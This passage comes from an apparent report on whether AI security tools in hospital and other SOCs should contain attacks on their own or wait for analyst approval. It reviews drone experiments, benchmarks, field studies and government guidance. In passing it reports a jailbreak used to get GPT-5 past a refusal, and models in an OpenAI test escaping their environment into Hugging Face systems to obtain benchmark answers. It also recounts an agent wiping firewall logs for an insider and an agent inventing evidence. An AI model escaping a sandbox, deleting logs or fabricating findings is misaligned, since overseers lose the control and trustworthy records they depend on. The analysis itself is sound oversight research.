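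A display's design can easily have as large an effect as who holds the authority. Porat and colleagues had five experienced operators monitor the condition of five simulated drones by comparing each reading with a paper checklist, and checking one drone took five minutes. After the researchers put all the drones on one screen and marked abnormal readings, checking one took two minutes, even when they doubled the number of drones. The same five people did every version, at least a month apart, so practice may account for some of the improvement. When an experiment changes both the display and the arrangement, as the MIT experiment partly did, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

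#### Accuracy of the aid

In the hospital model, approval was worth more when the tool was wrong more often, so differences in accuracy could reverse the result. The 2002 experiment varied the accuracy of its aid. In the MIT experiment, the software followed the rules of engagement exactly, and its only important weakness was that it fired on cancelled targets unless somebody intervened. Because the software was usually reliable, management by exception had a good chance of looking efficient.

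Automation can also lose its speed advantage when the aid is unreliable. In another experiment that Ruff and Calhoun summarise, people took longer to replan routes when automation was high, because they were checking suggestions they knew might be wrong. Accuracy is therefore a plausible cause of the conflict, but the aids in the two experiments went wrong in such different ways that it is hard to say how much of the conflict accuracy explains.

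#### Workload

The MIT versions differed in overall score only in the busy session, so an experiment with an easier task might show no difference even if one arrangement is better. This could be why Ruff's group did not replicate its first result. Workload is a less convincing explanation for why one experiment favoured consent and the other favoured exception, since both asked people to control up to four vehicles.

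The MIT data show that drones waited mostly because the participant had not realised that they needed attention. This accounted for 63% of the waiting time in the quiet session and 72% in the busy one. Waiting while the participant finished with another drone accounted for only 5% and 11%. If a SOC is similar, the queue model used earlier for approval requests underestimates the delay, because it assumes that the reviewer starts on the next request as soon as she is free.

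#### The veto window

Participants in the MIT experiment had up to 30 seconds to veto. Neither that experiment nor the 2002 experiment compared veto windows of different lengths, so neither can show whether management by exception would have done better or worse with a shorter or longer window.

Ruff and Calhoun describe a smaller study of three ways for an operator to switch from one drone's camera to another's. The first cut straight to the new view. The second automatically flew out to a high overview, held it for two seconds and flew in to the new camera. The third let the operator look around from the overview and decide when to fly in. The results favoured operator control, but Ruff and Calhoun note that a longer automatic overview might have done as well, so the benefit may have come from the extra time. Similarly, an approval step may outperform a veto partly because it stays open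 until the person has finished thinking.

#### What counted as success

Some of the measures on which exception did best in the MIT experiment were bound to favour it. Waiting time, for example, included the time a drone spent ready to fire before its operator gave the order, and software that fires by itself nearly eliminates that delay. The overall score was broader and penalised attacks on cancelled targets, but the result on that score depends on the size of the penalty.

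In an invented example, a team under exception destroys 18 correct targets and one wrong one, while a team under consent destroys 15 correct targets and no wrong ones. Exception is better if destroying one wrong target does less harm than destroying three correct ones does good. Otherwise, consent is better. A SOC that judges its tools by average time to containment in effect gives wrongful containment no weight, so automatic action will almost certainly score better.

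#### Sample size and participants

Three people per version is very few. Even if everyone in one group of three outscored everyone in the other, a two-sided rank test, which uses only the order of the scores, would give a *p*-value of 0.10. Mitchell and colleagues could report smaller values because they had two sessions from each person and used statistical models that assume more about the data.

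With groups this small, one person's way of coping can also shift the average. Cummings and Mitchell describe two overloaded participants in the busy session. One concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. The other tried to manage all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes before noticing, and missed six.

The problem is worse for rare mistakes. Each participant had about three chances to attack a cancelled target in the busy session, or nine per version. Even if the exception version truly doubled the error rate from 10% to 20%, there would be a 40% chance that its group made no more errors than an equal-sized group with the lower rate. Detecting that difference reliably (with 80% power) would take about 200 chances per version, or 67 participants with three chances each.

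The participants' backgrounds seem a less likely cause. In another simulator experiment with both consent and exception, pilots, air traffic controllers and people from neither profession did not differ significantly. Experience may still matter, particularly since none of the three groups consisted of professional drone operators.

Small samples and different versions of "consent" are enough to explain the conflicting results. The 2002 result is evidence that real approval can outperform exception, but the follow-up weakens that evidence. The MIT result is evidence that exception can outperform one distracting form of advice. Neither result is a good basis for a general rule.

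### Warning the pilot or flying the aircraft

The US Air Force has tried both a warning and an automatic response to prevent F-16 fighters from hitting the ground, where a few seconds matter. An older system warned the pilot to pull up but relied on him to do it. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The pilot is on the loop because he can override this manoeuvre.

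A warning is useless to a pilot who has lost consciousness, which can happen in hard turns. In one case, shown in a cockpit video made public in 2016, a student pilot blacked out and his F-16 dived towards the ground until the automatic system recovered it. If the system had needed his approval, he would have died, because he could not respond. This case is a stronger argument for automatic action than any of the drone experiments because it does not depend on a small difference in average scores.

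Several features make automatic action easier to accept here. The system acts only at almost the last moment when it can still save the aircraft, so an attentive pilot flying low on purpose should rarely notice it. The manoeuvre lasts seconds, and then the pilot has control again. An unnecessary activation usually causes only a brief climb, although this could be serious in combat or close to other aircraft. The right response is also nearly always the same.

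The hospital's tool shares one of these features, since the analyst may be unable to respond. If she is asleep, on another case or away from her desk, a request for approval is as useless as a warning to an unconscious pilot. This is the strongest argument for letting the tool isolate the server by itself.

The other features are harder to copy. An aircraft's computer can calculate the last safe moment from speed, height and terrain, and wait until then to act, but nobody can predict exactly when an intruder will start encrypting files. A security tool that tried to wait that long would often act too late, so it has to act early, when the evidence is weaker and the analyst might still have dealt with the problem herself. Disconnecting a file server also interrupts other people's work for as long as it stays offline, so a false activation is much more disruptive than a few seconds of unnecessary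 climbing.

### How far the results reach in a cyber incident

None of these comparisons took place in a SOC. Cleotilde Gonzalez's group at Carnegie Mellon University has run several experiments closer to that setting, in which people and AI systems defend a simulated network together. But an experiment that compares one kind of AI teammate with another does not test whether the teammate should wait for approval.

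Unlike the terrain and simulated targets in the drone experiments, an intruder can study the tool's rules and try to deceive it. An attacker who learns that a hospital's tool isolates any server with deleted backups could delete some backups to make the tool disrupt the wards. An approval step would give the analyst a chance to stop this, but the attacker could trigger so many requests that the important one waits in the queue. The drone experiments cannot show which weakness is worse.

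Cyber incidents are also more ambiguous. The MIT participants received a message when a target was cancelled, so a wrongful attack meant they had missed, forgotten or failed to act on it. The hospital's analyst may have no such message at 03:02, because the administrator has not told anyone about his work on the backups. A louder alert or a better timeline might have helped the drone operators, but neither can show the analyst work that nobody has recorded.

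The experiments are more useful as a guide to what a SOC should hold constant in its own trial. The same analysts would handle comparable replayed incidents with the same display and recommendations, and the only difference would be whether the tool acts or waits when an analyst does nothing. The replays would need to include harmless activity that looks like an attack, some of it staged to deceive the tool. To tell a 10% rate of wrongful isolation from a 20% rate, the SOC would need about 200 of these false alarms under each arrangement, for example ten for each of 20 analysts. It might need more, since one analyst's mistakes tend to be similar.

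## What has been measured in security operations centres

The trial outlined above would run the same incidents under both arrangements. Studies with security teams have mostly measured only how often an AI tool's analysis is right and what analysts do with it. Both matter for the choice between approval and automatic action, because the hospital model depended heavily on the reliability of the tool's alerts and the quality of the reviewer's decisions.

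### How often the tool's investigation is right

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on the work of a junior analyst. The models investigated 25 staged incidents, including ransomware attacks, hacked servers and malware delivered by email, and answered 229 questions about them. The incidents came from free exercises on websites that train security staff. Four of the models also judged whether each of 135 alerts was real.

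Each model worked as an agent on a Linux computer with forensic tools. It chose a next step, ran a command and summarised the output, repeating this until it answered the question, gave up or ran out of turns. The researchers rewrote questions that gave away part of the answer. For example, if an exercise asked which address carried out a port scan (a search for open network services), the models had to say whether there was any evidence of a scan before naming the address.

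| Model | Incidents with every answer right, out of 25 | Average share of answers right per incident |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 8 | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 81% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 58% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 1 | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0 | 23% |

The two columns differ so much because an incident averages about nine questions. A model that got each one right 82% of the time, independently of the others, would complete a nine-question incident only 17% of the time, or about four out of 25. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did better because its mistakes clustered. For example, if a model fails to extract a malicious file from the network traffic, it also gets the later questions about that file wrong.

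Whether 82% is good enough for containment depends on which answers are wrong. A tool that identifies the infected server but not how the intruder got in can still recommend the right isolation, although the intruder may come back the same way. Naming the wrong server causes a wrongful containment and leaves the attack running.

The best models did well at recognising scans and worse at following an intruder who had disguised their code. On one hard exercise that required searching a copy of a computer's memory, Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered a third of the questions and GPT-5 about a quarter. Finer comparisons between types of attack are unreliable because some percentages for the two newest models don't match the stated number of questions.

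How a model fails matters as much as how often to an analyst who has to approve the tool's recommendations. GPT-4o failed on 45% of questions, but in more than half of those cases it gave up, so the analyst at least knows she has to investigate herself. The newer GPT-5 failed on only 19%, but in about three-quarters of those cases it gave a confident wrong answer, which looks like a success.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 date from 2025, and newer models have since succeeded them. Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved twice as many complete incidents as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a tool built on a current model would probably score higher. The scores are more useful for identifying which kinds of error to look for than for estimating how often today's tools make them.

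The benchmark may also overstate the models' ability. Solutions to the exercises are available online and may have been in the training data, so the researchers reworded the scenarios and renamed the files. They also tested models on newer exercises, all on network traffic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 69% on the benchmark's network exercises to 60% on 68 questions published after its training data ended, and GPT-4o's fell from 51% to 37%. Jajodia and colleagues take the models' similar ranking on both sets as a sign that contamination had little influence. But the scores fell even though the newer questions kept their original, more leading wording. The newer exercises may have been harder. GPT-5 answered 17 of 20 newer questions correctly, an encouraging result from a small sample.

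The benchmark also guides the model's investigation with a series of questions, given one at a time, which the hospital's tool would not have at 03:00. When GPT-5 received all the questions at once, its average scores on the four types of exercise fell from 76–88% to 61–75%.

GPT-5 also refused some of the work as a violation of its usage policies. The researchers used a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to make a model ignore its restrictions, to get it to finish. A SOC would not want containment to depend on a jailbreak, and should find out before an incident whether its tool will refuse to examine malware.

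### Sorting real alerts from false ones

The best models did much better at judging single alerts. GPT-5 recognised 52 of the 55 real attacks and all 80 false alarms. Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognised 54 attacks but mistook seven false alarms for attacks.

About 41% of those alerts were real, a far higher share than most SOCs see. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large operational environment where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. If a SOC received 10,000 alerts, one of them real, a tool with Claude 4.5 Sonnet's error rate would probably catch the attack but would also report about 875 false alarms as real. GPT-5 made no errors on 80 false alarms, but its true error rate could still be nearly 4%, which would mean up to 370 false alarms reported as real.

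A tool that isolated a machine after every such report would be unusable, but one that only sorted alerts for a person would be very useful because it would remove over 90% of them from her queue. The same accuracy can therefore be good enough for automatic sorting but not for automatic containment. Even with sorting, nobody would look at the three attacks that GPT-5 dismissed unless the SOC checked a sample of the discarded alerts.

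The test data limit how far these results apply to the hospital's tool. The alerts all concerned network traffic from two public research collections, one from 2017. That tool would combine network traffic with logins, file changes and deleted backups, which could make its assessments either more reliable or more confusing.

### Whether the summary can be trusted

An analyst who approves an action often relies on the tool's summary of the incident. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) tested such summaries with 18 security analysts at Google, 12 of whom had more than ten years' experience. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash summarised 50 real incidents from 2022 and 2023, including break-ins to cloud systems, exposed passwords, malware and phishing. Its input included the investigators' notes but not their final summaries.

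Fifteen analysts then compared the AI's summaries with those that staff had written at the time. They preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%) and the AI's in 83 (39%). The analysts judged that the AI's summary omitted important details in 35% of the comparisons and contained factual errors in 42%. Each summary appeared in about four comparisons, so these are not percentages of summaries. The analysts spent a median of less than three and a half minutes on each comparison, so they may have overlooked some errors.

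The results were very different when people edited the AI's drafts. Two analysts who had not taken part earlier preferred the edited summaries in 77% of comparisons and the original human ones in 11%, and judged the two equally good in the rest. This fits the meta-analysis discussed earlier, in which people and AI together did better at creating things than at choosing between options.

However, the 77% probably overstates the AI's contribution. Staff wrote the original summaries during ordinary work, whereas the people who produced the edited ones knew they were in a study of summary quality. The summaries that participants wrote from scratch during the experiment would have made a fairer comparison, but the two judges saw the originals instead. With only two judges, personal taste could also have influenced the result.

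The 42% error rate shouldn't be applied to a current product, because Gemini 1.5 Flash is now an old model. Analysts took part between July and December 2024, and Google had retired the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro by September 2025. A more lasting lesson is that the analysts found errors by comparing the summary with the full record of the investigation, which an approver who reads only the summary cannot do.

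### Fourteen months in a university's SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) followed a tool through live work, unlike the two studies above. Two doctoral students worked as analysts at a large American university for about 14 months and built an AI agent around the job they were learning.

The agent takes a ticket (the record of an alert) and checks whether outside services flag an internet address as malicious, searches the university's logs for the machine that contacted it, and identifies the machine's owner. It then drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. All its tools are read-only, so it cannot disable an account, change a system or close a ticket. This is level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer suggests an action and leaves the rest to the person.

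Other analysts could use the agent during the last four months. The researchers examined 108 tickets that six analysts had run through it. Three of those analysts had run 100 of the tickets. Analysts reused the agent's text in 98 of the 108 closing reports (91%), word for word in 35 and partly in 63.

#### Why reuse is not accuracy

A high rate of reuse shows that analysts found the drafts usable, but an analyst could have reused a wrong draft as easily as a right one. Nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, and Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts were not independent judges of the agent's accuracy because they had read its reasoning before deciding.

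Midway through the study, the researchers changed the layout of the agent's standard report but left its reasoning and tools unchanged. The median similarity between draft and final report was 70% under the old instructions, 94% under the new ones, and 98% when analysts had written their own. Different analysts and tickets may account for part of the gap, but a measure that can rise so much with a change of layout is a poor guide to whether the investigation was correct. Even reports that analysts wrote from scratch were around 50% similar to the agent's draft, because both mentioned the same machines and addresses.

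Analysts kept the agent's verdict on 67% of tickets and its recommendation on 69%, but they accepted the text it wrote more often. The counts below are published figures, except for a few calculated from the totals.

| Agent's verdict | Analyst said harmless | Analyst said uncertain | Analyst said malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
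| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The analysts changed a third of the verdicts, so they clearly did more than click "approve". But 34 of their 36 changes made the verdict less alarming, and they never overruled the agent on the 38 alerts it called harmless. Perhaps all 38 were harmless, which is plausible when most alerts are. The results would look the same if analysts checked worrying reports carefully and let reassuring ones through. Without an independent check of those 38 tickets, we cannot tell which explanation is right, and any attack the agent missed would be among them.

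Many of the changes drew on knowledge the agent lacked. Of the 26 uncertain alerts that analysts called harmless, 15 concerned a kind of encrypted tunnel that looks suspicious in isolation but is ordinary on a network where students run their own devices. The analysts knew this, but it wasn't in any database the agent could search.

The agent also made plainer mistakes. In one ticket, the alert cited a malware sample as background, and the agent treated it as present on the machine under investigation. In another, the agent invented a suspicious web address, and the analyst found out only by asking where it had come from. Banstola and colleagues see that as evidence that the analysts stayed vigilant, but it is a single case. Estimating how many errors analysts usually catch would require planting a known number of them.

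#### Evidence that analysts could check

In its first four weeks, the agent reported its search results as text and processed only three tickets. Analysts had no quick way to tell real results from ones the model had made up, and one analyst insisted on repeating every search by hand.

The researchers then had the software capture a screenshot of each source's web page. The model could not fabricate these images because it produced only text. In the last four weeks plotted, analysts used the agent for 48% of the SOC's tickets, and 90% of the reports filed after the change kept at least some of the screenshots. The screenshots may not explain the whole increase in use, because the researchers also kept adjusting the agent and analysts were getting used to it. The result is still some of the best field evidence that analysts want proof they can check without redoing the work.

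As a safeguard, a screenshot proves only that a source displayed a result, not that the agent searched the right sources or interpreted the result correctly.

#### How much time it saved

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the agent saved its three heaviest users 30–50% of the time they spent on a ticket. They timed tickets only when analysts used the agent, so they relied on the analysts' memory of how long manual work took.

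| Analyst | Median time with the agent | Analyst's estimate of manual time | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 9.9 minutes | 10–20 minutes | About half |
| A3 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour for a new kind of case | About 40% |
| A5 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes for routine tickets, 20–30 for complex ones | 10 minutes per ticket |

The figures for A3 support a substantial saving. A5's reported saving of ten minutes is longer than the analyst's estimate for an entire routine ticket, so A5's figures support a substantial saving only if nearly all of this analyst's tickets were complex. The clock kept running when analysts stopped to do something else, so the recorded times overstate the effort, and the true savings could be larger than they look. But analysts chose which tickets to give the agent, and if they chose easy ones, part of the saving came from that choice.

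Most of the SOC's analysts were students who worked 10 to 20 hours a week and mainly did first-level triage. Managers gave the agent only to those they considered more experienced, all with at least six months in the job. More senior analysts might gain less because they already work quickly, or they might catch more of the agent's mistakes. The study also measured the time to close a ticket, which a tool could shorten by reducing paperwork without helping analysts contain an attack any sooner.

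### How analysts use AI elsewhere

Singh and colleagues studied a larger record of everyday use, consisting of 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked a language model over ten months. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the analysts used the model, GPT-4, mainly to interpret commands, scripts and system data, rather than as an authority on what to decide. About 31% of the questions were about understanding a command.

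That is about seven questions per analyst per month, so these analysts were consulting the model occasionally and not handing over their cases. This use of AI is low-risk because a wrong explanation causes harm only if the analyst believes it and acts on it. But the chatbot had no means of carrying out containment, so the analysts couldn't have delegated that to it, and their behaviour doesn't show what they would do with a more capable tool.

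Hahn and colleagues spent six months with a multinational company's security team and built tools with its staff for jobs such as writing database searches and tracing the cause of an incident. The staff were sceptical at first but kept using the tools, which the researchers attribute to having designed them together. As at the university, this is evidence that analysts will adopt a tool that fits their work, but adoption does not necessarily improve their decisions. Hahn and colleagues cite an earlier study in which analysts made limited use of a security tool that explained its reasoning, and the tool did not make them more accurate.

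Microsoft has run randomised trials of Security Copilot, its AI assistant for security teams. Random assignment prevents analysts from saving the tool for cases that suit it, which was a weakness of the university study. Ndichu and colleagues still class Microsoft's trial as vendor evidence, separate from peer-reviewed field studies. Hahn and colleagues note that Microsoft reports better overall results for triage and repair but leaves open how the assistant changes individual analysts' decisions and accountability. An analyst who investigates faster on average may still approve a rare recommendation that would shut down the wrong server, so a trial would need to include such cases to test approval decisions.

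Independent field evidence is scarce. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for screening security alerts, published between 2015 and 2026, and found that only a small subset were carried out in working SOCs. Most relied on public test data or simulations. Many tools work on a benchmark, but there is much less evidence that they keep working when the network, staff and attackers change.

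### What practitioners are willing to delegate

Practitioners are more cautious about AI for SOCs than its marketing suggests. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The interviewees included analysts, engineers, managers and people who test defences by attacking them, and all had used language models.

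Most practitioners valued the models for repetitive work such as writing reports and summarising threat news. A majority rejected them for core security decisions, including detecting attacks and analysing incidents. Many complained that general-purpose models lacked information about the organisation they were protecting. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft because large encrypted transfers at night resembled an intrusion. If that model had been able to isolate machines, it might have cut off the backup server each night.

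One analyst thought automatic response too risky, while another thought delay was more dangerous and pointed out that an administrator could unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Both could be right about different accounts, since a day's lockout is more serious for a doctor who needs patient records than for an office worker who needs email. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees said the volume of alerts made automation essential. The chief's team already used a language model for part of its incident response, including alerts about a single account logging in from two distant places within an impossibly short time.

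The practitioners rated over-reliance as the most serious risk, mainly because an analyst who trusts the tool too much may miss a real attack. A few admitted that they did not always check a model's output. One manager said over-reliance might develop when the tool works well and people skip one review, then another, until the model is making decisions that nobody agreed to delegate.

Many interviewees wanted models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to a person. That is sensible if the person has time and catches most of the mistakes. The evidence on approval casts doubt on both assumptions, and a more cautious model could make review less careful by sending more requests.

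These interviews record opinions, and some of the firmest were about uses that participants had only imagined. Thurner and colleagues mark which claims came from experience. For example, claims about reports drew on actual use, while objections to letting a model detect attacks by itself were mostly predictions. Models also improved a great deal during the 16 months of interviews, so an early participant's experience may no longer apply. The complaint about missing local knowledge is likely to stay relevant for longer, because a better model would still lack information about a backup job that nobody has recorded.

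### Tools that contain an attack first

In the university study, nothing happened unless an analyst acted. The records give a rough idea of what might have happened if the agent had carried out its own recommendations. It proposed action on at most 70 of the 108 tickets, because it never proposed any for alerts it classified as harmless. Analysts deleted the proposal on 34 tickets, in two cases because somebody had already taken the action. The agent would therefore have taken at least 32 actions that the analysts decided against, nearly half of everything it proposed.

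That is not a rate of wrongful containment, because some of the proposals may have been mild and the analysts may sometimes have been wrong to delete them. The agent also mostly ran on a fairly small model that fitted on the SOC's own hardware. Its verdicts did help to show which alerts were safer to act on. Analysts agreed with 22 of its 30 malicious verdicts (73%) and called only two of the 40 alerts it marked uncertain malicious (5%). If those percentages held for the hospital's alerts, a 15-minute approval step would be worthwhile for a "malicious" alert only if wrongful isolation cost more than about $830,000, and for an "uncertain" alert only if it cost more than about $16,000.

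Microsoft's automatic attack disruption, part of its Defender security suite, combines signals from computers, email, user accounts and cloud applications into one incident. When it detects an attack in progress with high enough confidence, it acts without an analyst's approval. It can disable a user's account, or contain a computer by having other protected machines refuse its connections. Analysts can see the action in the incident's record and undo it, so they are on the loop, but they have no set time in which to veto it before it happens.

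Microsoft presents this as a response for high-confidence cases, but the software itself estimates that confidence. Requiring several kinds of evidence should reduce false alarms, though agreement between signals is strong evidence only if a single harmless cause is unlikely to produce them all. At the hospital, for example, the administrator's work on the backups could explain all the suspicious signals.

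Software from Darktrace, a British security company, learns each device's normal behaviour and responds to unusual activity. Customers can choose human confirmation mode, in which the software recommends a response and waits for approval, or autonomous mode, in which it acts by itself. They can also require confirmation during office hours, when analysts are available, and allow autonomous action at night.

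The software can also respond without fully isolating a device, by blocking one unusual connection or restricting the device to its normal pattern of activity. If the hospital's tool did this, it might stop the strange transfers while leaving the wards their documents, so a mistake would do much less harm. But legitimate work is sometimes unusual too, especially during an emergency or a system upgrade, and restricting a device to its normal activity can block that work.

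### How to measure wrongful containment

None of the SOC studies described here counted how often a tool cut off a harmless machine or account. A vendor's figures for attacks stopped, or the average time to stop them, would not supply that rate either, because they leave out the mistakes. Buyers need to know how many automatic actions the tool took, how many were wrong, and how long the affected people went without their systems.

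The number of actions that analysts reverse is easy to count, but it is a misleading measure of mistaken containments. Analysts also reconnect machines after removing real malware, so some reversals follow correct containments. Some mistakes never lead to a reversal that anyone records as an error. For example, a technician may find an isolated laptop in the morning, assume it was infected, and wipe it. A better count would have someone who did not handle the incident review each action once the outcome is known, without seeing the tool's confidence score.

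If a product can either ask for confirmation or act on its own, a hospital could run it in confirmation mode for several months and keep every recommendation, including those that analysts refused. Before letting the tool act on its own, the hospital could review these records to see how many of the recommended isolations would have been wrong. Counting refusals would not be enough, because reviewers sometimes approve false alarms and refuse real ones.

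One hospital would struggle to collect enough cases. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of a tool's containments are wrong, a reviewer would need to check about 300 containments and find no mistakes. At one containment a week, that would take nearly six years, during which the vendor would probably have replaced the underlying model several times. A vendor with thousands of customers could gather 300 cases much faster, so an independent evaluator would probably need access to the vendor's records. But the average error rate across all customers could be low even if the rate was high at hospitals, where staff share computers and work through the night.

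## Deciding which actions need approval and when the arrangement should change

A hospital has to decide what its tool may do alone before it has years of data on the tool's error rate. But it can decide separately for each action and change the arrangement during an incident, for example when nobody answers a request for approval.

### Sorting actions by their consequences

Five criteria cover most of what matters:

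- Impact is what a mistake costs, and who bears the cost.
- Reversibility depends on the consequences as well as the action.
- Reach is the number of people and systems that depend on the target.
- Confidence is the strength of the evidence that the attack is real and that this action would help.
- Time is how long the team can wait before the action becomes useless.

The table applies them to eight actions. The arrangements are judgements about a typical hospital, not research findings. The automatic ones assume strong evidence; when the evidence is weak, a person should approve the action first.

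| Action | If the tool is wrong | Undoing it | Time in a real attack | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect logs | Almost no harm | Nothing to undo | Minutes | Automatic |
| Block a known malicious web address | A few people cannot open a site | Seconds | Seconds | Automatic |
| Isolate one office laptop | One person stops work | Minutes | Minutes | Automatic, with an alert to the analyst |
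| Disable an ordinary user's account | One person loses access, which is serious for a doctor on duty | Minutes | Minutes | Automatic for office staff, approval for clinical staff |
| Isolate the file server | Several wards lose their documents | Minutes, but harm to patients may be permanent | Minutes | Approval if somebody can answer in time |
| Disable an administrator's account | The person who could repair the damage is locked out | Minutes if a second administrator is available | Minutes | Approval, with a fast route to a second person |
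| Shut down a plant controller | Equipment stops, perhaps dangerously | Hours, and any injury is permanent | Depends on the plant | Approval from the plant's operator as well as the SOC |
| Delete records or logs | The hospital loses data or evidence | Impossible without a backup | Rarely urgent | Approval, or no access at all |

An action's effect depends as much on its target as on the command. Isolating a laptop is a minor action unless the laptop runs a scanner in radiology, so the hospital needs an up-to-date list of what each machine does. Small actions can also add up to a large disruption, as when isolating forty laptops could close a department even though each isolation is easy to reverse.

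Deleting records is the easiest row to settle, because waiting does almost no harm. The file server is the hardest, because its impact and reach are reasons to require approval, while the time pressure is a reason to act automatically. The hospital can use the expected-loss model to weigh these factors only if it has some idea of the losses involved.

Preparation can move an action to a different row. If the wards have a read-only copy of their documents on another machine, isolating the file server does much less harm. A spare administrator account, locked away for emergencies, makes it safer to disable the usual one.

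### What governments recommend

The fullest official advice on AI agents is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from May 2026. Six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) wrote it. They advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require a person's approval before any high-impact action, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records.

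They also want organisations to hold any request to delete logs until a person reviews it. In one of their scenarios, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs software updates to patch every machine and clean up the firewall logs at the same time. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

The agencies want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when approval is necessary. Otherwise an agent could avoid the approval step by classifying an action as minor. A rule written by people can still depend on the agent's judgement. For example, "Ask before isolating a critical server" offers little protection if the agent decides which servers are critical.

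They also want an agent to stop by default when a case is uncertain and refer it to a person. They call this failing safe, but stopping is only safe if doing nothing is safe. An agent that stops before paying a doubtful invoice causes a short delay, but if the hospital's tool stops on mixed evidence at 03:00, when nobody is at the desk, the ransomware keeps running.

An organisation should extend autonomy in stages, starting with limited access and low-risk tasks, and withdraw it after failures. The agencies don't give an error rate at which to move to the next stage. A hospital could base that decision on records from a trial in confirmation mode, but those records cover only one version of the tool. If the vendor replaces the underlying model, the hospital has reason to go back a stage until it has checked the new one.

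The guidance is not entirely consistent. Its introduction limits agentic AI to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out using an agent to isolate the hospital's server even with approval. But its later advice on approving high-impact actions suggests the agencies expect agents to propose them.

The Australian Signals Directorate is more permissive in its separate guidance on cyber defence. It accepts autonomous actions that are narrow, approved in advance and reversible, but asks for human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions". Isolating a laptop is reversible but also changes the laptop's state. The sensible interpretation is that advance approval is enough. Restoring a system from backup needs approval at the time, because it can overwrite data.

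The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the main points in a statement on 24 July, after AI models in an OpenAI test left their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform used by AI researchers. The models were trying to get the solution to a benchmark task, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards that normally restrict this behaviour. The directorate still expects agents to become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders. It recommends approval points for higher-risk activities, ways to halt an agent, and more autonomy only as assurance improves. The incident shows that a capable agent may work around a boundary, but it can't be used to estimate how often a defensive tool with its safeguards on would do so.

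Operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes such as a water plant's pumps or a hospital's ventilation, has separate guidance. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate, with agencies including the NSA, published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (NSA, 2025). It advises plants to limit AI's active control unless a human is in the loop, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments.

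The principles cover AI rather than automation in general. They call for plants to set thresholds at which control returns to non-AI systems, and conventional safety systems with fixed logic already shut equipment down without human approval. The principles are mainly about AI that helps run a plant, so they apply to a security tool partly by extension, but a controller that stops at the wrong moment is just as dangerous if the command came from the SOC.

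All this advice is based on the agencies' judgement rather than on experiments comparing approval with automatic action. The agencies also assume that a human approver is a useful safeguard, but the evidence on approval gives some reason to doubt this.

### The cost of approving every step

Suppose responding to an incident takes 20 steps, from the first log search to the final isolation, and each step waits two minutes for a person's approval. The approvals alone take 40 minutes, longer than the average breakout time CrowdStrike reports. If only the isolation needs approval, the wait is two minutes.

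Sasha Slankamenac, the AI specialist quoted earlier, told IT-Online that requiring a human click at every step tends to restore the delay that automation was meant to remove. He would rather have people set the policy and approve the important decisions. He would let an agent gather evidence or isolate one machine with little or no approval, but would narrow its authority as actions become harder to reverse, have wider effects or change who has access to what. He would bar agents from some actions entirely.

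This is one practitioner's opinion, but the evidence on approval supports it. The testers who reviewed Claude Code's commands caught fewer dangerous ones as a session went on, so answering 19 unnecessary requests could make the analyst worse at judging the twentieth, the one that matters most.

Slankamenac also wants an organisation's leaders to say which processes must not be interrupted, and where they can accept that one or two per cent of automatic actions will be mistakes that somebody has to reverse by hand. That sets a useful target, but the harm caused by a given error rate depends on the action. An error rate of two per cent is a nuisance when the system is blocking web addresses but could harm patients when it is isolating file servers.

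His position is closer to the official advice than it first appears, because the agencies do not ask for approval of every step either. Both would let a tool gather evidence without approval but not delete records without it. They are more likely to disagree about urgent, high-impact actions, such as isolating the file server.

### A formula for autonomy

Mohsin and colleagues try to calculate how much autonomy an AI tool should have for each task. Their formula is

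*A* = 1 − (λ₁*C* + λ₂*R*)(1 − *T*),

where *A* is autonomy, *C* is the task's complexity, *R* is its risk and *T* is the analysts' trust in the tool, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much complexity and risk matter. Both reduce autonomy, but trust shrinks their effect.

Trust has its own formula,

*T* = α₁*E* + α₂*P* + α₃(1 − *U*),

where *E* is how well the tool explains itself, *P* is its past performance and *U* is its uncertainty. The three weights add up to 1.

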